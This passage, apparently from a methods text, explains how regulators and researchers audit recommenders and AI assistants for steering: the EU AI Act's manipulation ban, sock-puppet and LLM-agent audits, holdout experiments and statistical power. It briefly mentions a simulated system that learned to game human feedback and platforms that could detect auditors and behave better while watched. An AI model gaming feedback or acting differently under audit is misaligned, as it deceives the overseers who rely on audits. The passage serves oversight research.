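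Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), which do not bind the courts, "purposefully" mostly does not require intention, although the word suggests it. A technique counts as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to do so, and the ban applies to systems that manipulate without any human intending it. The guidelines give the examples of a system that learned manipulation from its training data and one that learned to game human feedback, which is what Williams and colleagues produced in simulation. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count, provided the company has taken appropriate precautions. The intention test and the comparison of model versions could therefore still matter in a dispute, as evidence that the behaviour was systematic.

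The authorities need to establish causation. The phrase about a decision that people would not otherwise have taken sets a counterfactual baseline in law, and a company can answer that its users wanted the outcome anyway. The European Commission asks for a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and the effect need not have fully materialized if the evidence indicates that it is likely. This is a lower standard than a statistically significant result from a field experiment. Under Recital 29 of the Act, nobody need have intended the harm, and it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the system and beyond the company's control.

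The guidelines normally judge a technique by its effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they also allow authorities to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. This matters because a system that exploits 2% of its users could have a tiny average effect across all of them. The threshold of significant harm will exclude many other cases. An assistant that moves travellers from one decent hotel to another at a similar price would probably fall outside Article 5, even if an experiment measured the effect perfectly, but a chatbot that encourages dependent users to take drugs might well fall within it. A year after the prohibition took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action under Article 5, so how authorities will weigh such evidence remained untested.

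## Sock-puppet audits

Outside researchers and regulators can seldom randomize a platform's users, but they can open accounts on it. A sock puppet is an account that researchers use to pose as a user and record what the system shows. Because the researchers control everything a puppet does, they can make two puppets that differ in only one respect, which is impossible with two real people.

### How an audit works

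*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) divides an audit into three steps. Researchers first create accounts and give each one a history, for instance by having it watch a few dozen videos claiming that the earth is flat. Each account then opens a starting video and chooses later ones by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation, while a program records everything the platform offers. Finally, the researchers compare what different kinds of accounts were offered.

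Two puppets with the same history still receive different recommendations, because platforms randomize some of what they show, test new features on some accounts and constantly add new videos. Chandio and colleagues therefore ran identical puppets from one location and within seconds of each other. The differences among identical puppets measure the noise, and a difference between two kinds of puppet counts only if it is larger than that noise.

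Sock-puppet audits work only if the platform mistakes the puppet for a person. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur argue that auditing an AI system has an advantage over auditing a human organization, because staff can behave better while someone is watching, whereas an algorithm's answers to an auditor are guaranteed to match its ordinary behaviour. The guarantee fails if the system can tell auditors from users. Platforms look for automated accounts to block them, and a platform that recognized an audit could serve the puppet a feed with less steering. Researchers reduce the risk by giving puppets humanlike pauses and residential internet addresses, but they can't verify from outside the platform that the disguise worked.

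### The behaviour written into the puppet

Suppose a puppet with a far-right viewing history always clicks the top recommendation, and much of what it then watches is far-right. This doesn't show that the recommender is steering, because the audit has no counterfactual baseline. As Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, a person with the same history who ignored the recommendations might have watched just as much far-right material, in which case the recommender added nothing. Records of real viewers are also incomplete, since they show what people watched but not what the platform offered them.

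The rule also affects what the puppet sees next. The recommender counts each click on a top recommendation as a sign of interest, so a puppet that accepts every one gives it different feedback than a more selective person would.

Studies of YouTube have contradicted each other partly because of such choices. Some researchers concluded that its recommender favours popular, mainstream videos, and others that it promotes obscure and extreme ones. Chandio and colleagues kept the platform the same and varied the method. They trained each puppet on 32 videos, which were either fringe videos averaging 25,000 views or popular videos on the same topics averaging 5.9 million, and then started it from either an obscure video or a popular one. Changing the starting video shifted the average popularity of the recommendations by 1.5 to 2.9 million views beyond the noise, while changing the entire training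 history shifted it by 0.8 to 1.8 million, so one recent video could outweigh the 32 before it.

Search depth made an even larger difference. Videos recommended directly beside the starting video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth step averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. Auditors studying the same recommender could therefore correctly report that YouTube promotes mainstream videos or that it leads users toward increasingly obscure ones, depending on whether they recorded only the first step or looked at the tenth.

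Auditors also disagree about whether puppets need real accounts, which are expensive to create because platforms ask for phone numbers. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between logged-in puppets and puppets that YouTube could recognize only by a browser cookie. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that logged-out browsing did produce different results, as measured by how closely the recommendations resembled the viewing history. Logging in is the safer choice, because Chandio and colleagues' null result is weak evidence that accounts make no difference. It rests on four crawls of each kind, all using popular videos, and its confidence interval allows for a difference of nearly a million views in either direction. If the latest video dominates the recommendations, a poorer record of the earlier ones would also be hard to notice.

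### Bots that copy a real viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by having bots copy real people. They used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. From the 4,583 members who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew 24,871 histories of 120 consecutive videos and grouped them by the political slant of the news in the first 60. Only 1.1% of the histories were mostly far-right, so the researchers oversampled them. They chose 93 far-right histories, divided into light, medium and heavy groups, and 32 centrist ones.

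For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same data for inferring their preferences. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. The other three followed only recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. With two or three repetitions for most histories, there were 1,304 runs of 120 videos each.

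The researchers scored every video by the political slant of its channel. Zero is the centre, positive scores are to the right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. They then calculated

gap = slant of the real person's videos − slant of the recommended videos that the bot watched

For a right-wing viewer, a positive gap means the person went further right than the recommendations led. The gap was positive under all three rules and largest for the homepage. It was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60. Thirty such videos therefore widened it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. The gap would have changed over the 60 steps if following recommendations led to ever more extreme videos, but it did not. Far-left histories gave similar results.

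People who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them afterwards. After such bursts, the bots that followed recommendations moved less far to the right than the people did, and the gap between them was wider than usual. This suggests that the later viewing came from a change in what the people wanted rather than from the recommender overreacting.

A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending the kind of video a viewer has stopped watching. Each bot followed the history of one of 44 medium or heavy far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still included a few far-right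 videos 90 videos after the switch. It changed more slowly after the longer history.

These findings describe YouTube in early 2023. The company had changed its recommender in 2019 and said that this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%, so the results do not refute complaints about the older system. If those changes produced the moderating effect, the operator intended that influence. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the recommender might respond differently at a human pace.

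Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap to the viewer's own preference, but this interpretation is questionable. The real viewer had been using YouTube with recommendations on, perhaps for years, so any effect they had already had on his taste is counted as his preference. The bots also choose videos at random. If three of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right, a bot picks a far-right video about one time in ten and its viewing stays moderate overall, while a viewer who wants far-right videos can click on one every time. The experiment is good evidence that the recommender did not push people towards extreme videos, but much weaker evidence on whether it made those videos easier to find for people already looking for them.

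### Language-model agents on X

A bot that replays a history can't react to anything new, and it can only represent people in the panel. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide what puppets did on X, formerly Twitter. They wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic traits from US census data with one of the political types the Pew Research Center uses to classify Americans. GPT-4o received the persona with each post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

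The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They were scheduled for eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. They recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts in total.

All accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, so the researchers could change what X knew about a user without changing how the user behaved. Let π be the persona's rule for reacting to posts. Let s₀ and s₁ be two values of a signal that X can see, such as a birth date that makes the user 25 or 55, and let Y summarize the feed, for example as the share of toxic posts. The quantity of interest is

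Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here π is the same in both terms. In an ordinary comparison of younger and older users, π would differ, and the result would mix X's response to age with its response to what older people click on. Each persona had a baseline version and three variants: one with a different age, one with a different gender (which X could infer from the display name), and one with an internet address in a different place.

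The two accounts can click on different things even though they follow the same fixed rule. If X shows different posts to the account that seems older, the rule will produce different reactions, which will change the feed further. Δ includes this feedback, which a real user would also experience.

### What the two feeds contained

The comparison of the For You and Following feeds does not depend on the changes to age, gender or location. Morosini and colleagues define amplification as how much more common, in percent, a kind of post was in For You than in Following. An asterisk marks figures they could not distinguish from zero.

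| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

These are relative changes, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figures measure the whole difference between the feeds, not only the effect of ranking. X also influenced the baseline, because the agents had chosen whom to follow from accounts that X suggested.

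GPT-4o also used social media oddly, opening the replies to 57% of posts, liking 6%, and following only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. If the left-leaning personas often opened the replies under toxic posts by political opponents, X may have treated this as a sign of interest, and part of the 80% would then come from the behaviour written into the puppets. Morosini and colleagues concede that the model's habits may have affected the size of the amplification. These habits probably did not create the general tilt towards right-leaning posts, which was already 29.8% on the accounts' first day, when X had little behaviour to learn from.

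That tilt was about the same for left-leaning and right-leaning personas, so personalization to their politics does not explain it. A ranking model trained on engagement may have learned to favour right-leaning posts because they were popular in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, or someone at X may have adjusted the ranking on purpose. According to Cen and Alur, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot establish developers' intentions.

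### Changing age, gender and location

The experiment on signals measured the difference between a kind of post's share in For You and its share in Following. Morosini and colleagues tested the effects of three signals on six outcomes, the five in the table and the share of posts by authors with many followers. Of the 18 average effects, two were significant at the 5% level, about one more than expected by chance. An older birth date increased the difference for toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the difference for polarizing content by 1.6 points. Neither effect remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

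The same change sometimes had opposite effects on different personas. Of the 252 effects on individual personas, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each outcome, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to a demographic signal depends on the rest of the user's profile, and that an audit of averages alone can miss discrimination against a subgroup. They rightly call this part of the analysis exploratory, since joint tests of this kind tend to reject somewhat too often when groups are small.

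### Why the number of accounts matters

Morosini and colleagues planned to run 1,120 accounts, 280 in each of the four conditions, but ran only 826 because many failed X's verification checks during creation. For two equal groups of n accounts each, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/n), measured in standard deviations of the outcome between accounts.

| Comparison | Planned accounts per group | Minimum detectable effect | Actual accounts per group | Minimum detectable effect |
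|---|---|---|---|---|
| All personas together | 280 | 0.24 | 191 to 219 | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| A single persona | 20 | 0.89 | About 15 | About 1.0 |

An effect of one standard deviation is very large, so most real effects on single personas would go undetected. Those that reached significance would tend to be overestimated, because a modest effect crosses the threshold only when random variation inflates the estimate.

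The averages across personas are more precise, but they do not rule out effects that matter. The confidence interval for the effect of an older birth date on political content runs from −1.3 to +2.7 percentage points. Political posts were only about 5.4 points more common in For You, so age could change that difference by half without contradicting the data. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the accuser. An audit with little power will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis even when it is false.

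It is tempting to count posts instead, since there were nearly 300 for each account. But the researchers randomized accounts, and the posts that one account sees resemble each other because they reflect the same history. If ρ is the correlation between two posts shown to the same account, then m posts carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 posts are worth about 10, and no number of further posts would bring the total above 10. Treating them all as independent would make the standard errors more than five times too small. Morosini and colleagues avoided this by allowing for correlation within accounts. For the contrast between left-leaning and right-leaning users, even the number of accounts is misleading, because it rests on eight personas of one kind and six of the other. The researchers resampled whole personas to get their confidence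 intervals, which is the right approach but tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few.

A recent audit of TikTok shows how much can depend on single accounts. *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report by the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes how researchers tested whether TikTok obeys the EU's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. They set up accounts posing as minors and as adults with the same interests. GPT-4.1 labelled each video's topic. Under a fixed rule, each account watched, liked and bookmarked videos whose topic matched its interest and skipped the others.

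The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. The subtraction corrects for topics, such as beauty, that may be common in advertisements across TikTok. By this measure, TikTok did not appear to tailor formal advertisements to minors, but it did tailor influencers' promotions, most strongly those that lacked a disclosure label.

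There were only eight accounts, one for each combination of age and interest. The two assigned to politics were shown many videos from narrow niches, such as Pakistani politics or AI-generated satire. These videos were hard to label, so the researchers dropped politics from the analysis. With only one account of each kind, nobody can tell whether this outcome was typical. The significance tests counted advertisements, not accounts, so they do not show that another pair of accounts would produce the same result.

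### Chatbots and generative search

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly if it does not remember earlier conversations, but the answers vary.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, measured this variation in Reddit Answers, a search tool that answers questions by summarizing Reddit discussions. They adapted 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 communities and asked each one three times, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, 42% of the pairs of runs drew on exactly the same posts, and the median overlap among the remaining pairs was 26%. For questions from small communities, only 25% of pairs drew on exactly the same posts.

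Nearly all the variation in the answers came from the search for sources. Two runs on a question from a large community gave almost identical answers in 90% of cases when they found the same posts, but in only one of 8,657 pairs when they found different posts. An auditor can therefore focus on which sources the system retrieves, because the wording depends on them.

Repetition also helps distinguish a lasting slant from chance. Only 16 to 18% of the retrieved posts came from the community where the question originated, and the tool favoured comments that were already prominent and had a formal or directive tone over those describing personal experience. For 79% of a sample of 589 questions, the original post matched the question more closely than any retrieved post did. That benchmark is harsh because the researchers derived each question from its original post, and because a tool can reasonably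 retrieve a different discussion with better answers.

Goyal and colleagues removed most demographic details from their questions, so they did not test whether answers depend on who is asking. An auditor can test this with paired personas, asking the same question twice with one stated fact about the user changed. For example, she could tell the travel assistant that she is 30 in one version and 60 in the other. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, so she has to repeat both versions or ask many different questions.

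Suppose she uses Q different questions and asks each one R times per persona. Let σ² be the variance of answers to the same question, and τ² the variance of the persona's true effect from one question to the next. If conversations are independent, the average difference between the personas has a variance of

(τ² + 2σ²/R) / Q

Suppose σ² is 0.16 for whether the assistant recommends the chain, and the effect of age varies between questions with a standard deviation of ten percentage points (τ² = 0.01). With 200 questions asked once per persona, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points. Asking each question ten times reduces it to 4.1 points, while asking 2,000 different questions once reduces it to 3.6 with the same number of answers. Repeating the original 200 questions cannot reduce it below about two points, because repetition does not shrink the term τ²/Q.

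A difference in the answers given to two personas is not necessarily steering. A 60-year-old may be more likely to want a hotel with a lift, and a good assistant might take that into account. The cleanest comparisons change a fact that should make no difference to the answer, or state the user's requirements so fully that age should no longer affect it.

Goyal and colleagues ran their repeats in immediate succession because, after days or weeks, new posts and votes would have changed the material being searched, and they could not have separated this from random variation. An auditor who wants to measure change over time instead needs several runs on each date. If two runs in January share 60% of their sources, and a January run and a June run also share 60%, there is no sign of change. If the January and June runs share only 40%, something has changed, but it could be the model, the operator's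 instructions or the material being searched. Supplying the same documents on both dates, where the system allows it, rules out the last explanation.

Auditing an assistant that remembers earlier conversations raises the same difficulties as auditing a feed, because the answers an account receives depend on its history.

A sock-puppet audit can establish what a system serves and to whom, but it can't measure how that content changes beliefs, because puppets have none. The left-leaning personas on X kept the same politics after three weeks of extra toxic posts because their instructions stayed the same. A person might have become angrier, got used to the tone or closed the app. An audit can use real users instead of personas by comparing their feeds with the algorithm on and off, but measuring how a feed affects their opinions requires assigning it to them at random, as researchers did in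 a field experiment on X in 2023.

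## Randomized holdouts on live platforms

A randomized holdout measures a system's effect on real users by withholding the system, or one of its features, from a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else. The travel assistant's operator could run this test by removing, for a random 1% of users, the instruction to favour the chain. The chain's share of bookings in that group would be the counterfactual baseline for the other 99%.

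Companies constantly run A/B tests, which have the same structure as holdouts but usually last a week or two and try out a change before launch. A holdout continues after launch, sometimes for years, so it can detect effects that take time to build.

### Twitter's chronological group

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1% of users worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. All of the researchers worked for Twitter or had consulted for it.

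They counted a user as having encountered a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A set of tweets reaches everyone who encounters at least one of them, and its amplification is

(share of ranked-timeline users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

An amplification of 0% means the tweets were equally likely to reach a user on either timeline, and 100% means ranking doubled the chance.

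The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

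Yet the amplification of individual politicians had no significant association with their party. Both results can be true, because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10% of users on the chronological timeline and 20% on the ranked one, an amplification of 100% each. If the same people always see both, the party's amplification is also 100%. If the politicians share an audience on the chronological timeline but have separate audiences on the ranked one, the party's reach rises from 10% to 40%, an amplification of 300%. Whether the algorithm favours the right therefore depends partly on whether one measures amplification for parties or for individual politicians.

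The result for American news depended on which company had rated the outlets. With AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. With Ad Fontes ratings, ranking amplified the partisan left by 10.5%, noticeably less than the other groups.

Huszár and colleagues think their figures understate the effect of ranking. People on the chronological timeline still saw posts that accounts they followed had found through ranking and shared, which made the groups more alike. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly because of the experiment.

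The holdout shows that ranking caused the difference in exposure, but not why. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a later study of Twitter under Elon Musk, found that right-leaning accounts probably gained exposure because they behaved in ways the algorithm rewarded, such as posting agitating content, and not necessarily because of their politics. If so, the tilt is a learned influence, a by-product of a model that predicts engagement. But these accounts also benefited from Musk's attention, and the evidence is correlational, so it can't rule out deliberate favouritism.

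### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Twitter's study measured only what people saw. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also measured what they came to think. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could randomize the feed without the company's cooperation. They used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month, 76% of whom were on the algorithmic feed, the default. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one the person had been using, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 participants completed a final survey.

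This gave the researchers two experiments. Of the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, about half switched to the algorithmic feed and the rest stayed, so comparing the two groups measured the effect of turning the algorithm on. The researchers used the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed to measure the effect of turning it off.

The main outcome was an index of political attitudes that combined questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off had no detectable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

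The averages behind these estimates have a striking pattern.

| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
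| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The last three columns are similar, and the first is lower. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people who had avoided it looked much like people who had used it all along, while those who left it kept their views. An algorithm whose effect outlasts its use would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove such an effect, because people in the first two columns had chosen a different feed from those in the last two.

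Low power doesn't explain the null result. The p-value for turning the algorithm off implies a standard error of about 0.023 and a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If turning the algorithm off had undone the effect of turning it on, the estimate should have been near −0.12.

### What stays behind when the algorithm is off

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological feed, and posts by news organizations were 15.5 points less common. People who turned the algorithm on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists. People who turned it off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed, so posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm still appeared in their chronological feeds.

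To test this explanation, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that people switched to the algorithm would have seen had they switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. The algorithm therefore changed what people would see without it. It is less certain that this change explains why attitudes persisted, because the researchers did not randomize which accounts people followed.

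The asymmetry could instead come from differences between the two groups of users. Choosing the chronological feed takes a deliberate step, and the people who take it may care more about control or react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that reweighting does not account for unmeasured differences in personality.

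If the explanation is right, most holdouts have a weakness, because they draw on existing users. Suppose the travel assistant has convinced people over two years that independent hotels are risky, raising the chain's share of their bookings from 20% to 30%. The operator now withholds the assistant from a random group for a month. If those people remain convinced, the chain gets 30% of the bookings in both groups, and the holdout shows no effect. That is a correct estimate of the effect of one more month of the assistant, but measuring the effect of having had it at all requires people who never used it.

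The members of Twitter's holdout had never had a ranked timeline, but Huszár and colleagues studied only the content that reached them. A platform could combine the advantages of the two studies by holding out a random share of new accounts from their first day and surveying them later.

The algorithm partly created the demand for these accounts, since participants whom the researchers kept on the chronological feed followed fewer of them. Steering is still hard to separate from demand, because participants chose the accounts themselves and a platform could cite those choices as evidence of what its users want. The experiment also can't distinguish learned from intended influence. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with a system that learned to maximize engagement, but an owner who wanted to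 promote conservative posts could have produced the same shift in attitudes.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm was Meta's experiment with outside academics around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. The sample included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

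The change of feed had a large effect on what people saw, and they spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But the change had no significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the news, or political participation.

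This experiment turned the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. Nobody has tested the effect of turning the algorithm on at Facebook, so we don't know whether it had already changed users' attitudes by 2020. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook, losing both the algorithm and the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced political polarization in 2018 and self-reported net votes for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings fit the explanation based on follows, but leaving a platform changes many other things that could also account for them.

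Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may be too short to change polarization. They also noted that people on the chronological feed saw posts from friends who still had the algorithmic feed. Some participants replaced time on Facebook and Instagram with time on TikTok and YouTube, so the baseline included other companies' algorithms.

A more serious criticism concerns the control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary news feed around the election, some of them to suppress untrustworthy news, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

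The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would otherwise have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 78% of the chronological feed's, a gap of 22%. The true correction is probably smaller because the measures covered only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Even so, the finding that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation may be due in large part to emergency measures in place for a few unusual weeks.

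The criticism is less damaging to the null result on attitudes, but it limits what that result shows. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made safer, and the ordinary algorithm might have affected attitudes more. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers register their plans in advance while platforms register nothing, so a company that knows of a study could adjust its feed to look better. Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed as its observer, praised the studies' rigour but concluded that Meta's control of the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

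A July 2026 paper from the project found that removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds did not measurably change their beliefs. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary on the paper, warns that platforms may use this result to exonerate themselves. Most users had seen little content from untrustworthy sources, so removing it could hardly have changed average beliefs much, even if it mattered to the few who saw a lot.

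### Randomizing from the user's side

Researchers can also alter a feed after it leaves the platform. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, by Beckwith, describes an experiment in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension they had written. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed, used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and reordered the posts before they appeared.

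For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people saw more of this content in their feeds, less of it, or the usual amount. Those who saw less became warmer towards the opposing party by just over two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare the shift to about three years of change in affective polarization, but it is not known whether the shift lasted.

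In the X feed experiment, seven weeks with the full algorithm did not change affective polarization. This doesn't conflict with the extension experiment's result, because the treatments differed. X's algorithm changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, and some of these changes may offset each other. The extension changed people's exposure to one kind of post. Its experiment can therefore show that a certain kind of ranking would steer people, but not that X's own ranking does. Showing that would also require measuring how much more hostile content X's algorithm displays than the chosen baseline.

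In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They then asked the users about every tweet, in random order. Because each person judged both sets, stable differences between people cancelled out, making the comparison more precise than one between two separate groups of the same size.

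Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 46% expressed hostility towards a political group, compared with 38% in the chronological set. The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. That figure reflects reactions to single tweets a moment after reading them, and the effect may fade.

Milli and colleagues also tested the usual defence of such algorithms, that they show people what they want. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.18. Stated preferences are therefore a poor explanation of the political content the algorithm showed. The users were judging tweets they had just read, and a person can click on a tweet that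 makes her angry and sincerely wish she saw fewer like it, which weakens the objection that clicks reveal people's wishes better than surveys do.

### How small an effect a live experiment can detect

A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the interval for turning X's algorithm on, 0.04 to 0.21, implies a standard error of 0.17 / 3.92, or about 0.043. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.12 standard deviations with 80% power, almost exactly the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found. With 1,206 people in two equal groups, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.058 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.16. The researchers reduced the standard error by adjusting for traits such as party affiliation, which explain much of the variation in political attitudes.

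The researchers did no power calculation before recruiting as many people as their budget allowed. If the true effect was only 0.06, the experiment had a 29% chance of producing a significant result, and significant estimates would have averaged about 0.11. The result is good evidence that the algorithm changed attitudes, but the effect could easily be half as large as reported. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, so a larger study is needed to check this.

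Spending is harder to measure than political attitudes. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments on online advertising, most of which reached millions of customers. The median experiment's confidence interval for return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

Their earlier working paper, Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, explains why with a typical campaign by a large retailer. The campaign costs 14 cents per person and lasts two weeks, and to return 25% on its cost it has to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The effect is thus 0.0047 standard deviations. Entering these numbers into the sample-size formula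 gives

n per group = 2(2.8)² × (75 / 0.35)² ≈ 720,000

Two groups of nearly 750,000 people each, followed for two weeks, make nearly three million person-weeks, which is only enough to show that the campaign had some effect. Distinguishing a good return from a poor one can easily take more than ten million person-weeks. An experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss the effect of this profitable campaign about three times out of four.

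Observational data do not solve the problem. In another of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the company shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, this targeting creates a difference in purchase rates 600 times as large as the advertisement's break-even effect. An analyst would have to remove almost all of that bias to detect the effect.

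The travel assistant falls between these cases. Detecting a rise in the chain's share of bookings from 20% to 25% takes about 1,000 bookings per group. But if only 1% of users book a hotel during the experiment, the share of all users who book the chain rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, and detecting that takes about 125,000 users per group. Comparing only users who booked would require somewhat fewer users, but the assistant may also affect who books, which would mean the two sets of bookers are no longer comparable.

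### People who change feeds or drop out

Outside researchers can't force anyone to stay on a feed. In the X experiment, 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The figure was 89% among those who let the researchers check through a browser extension.

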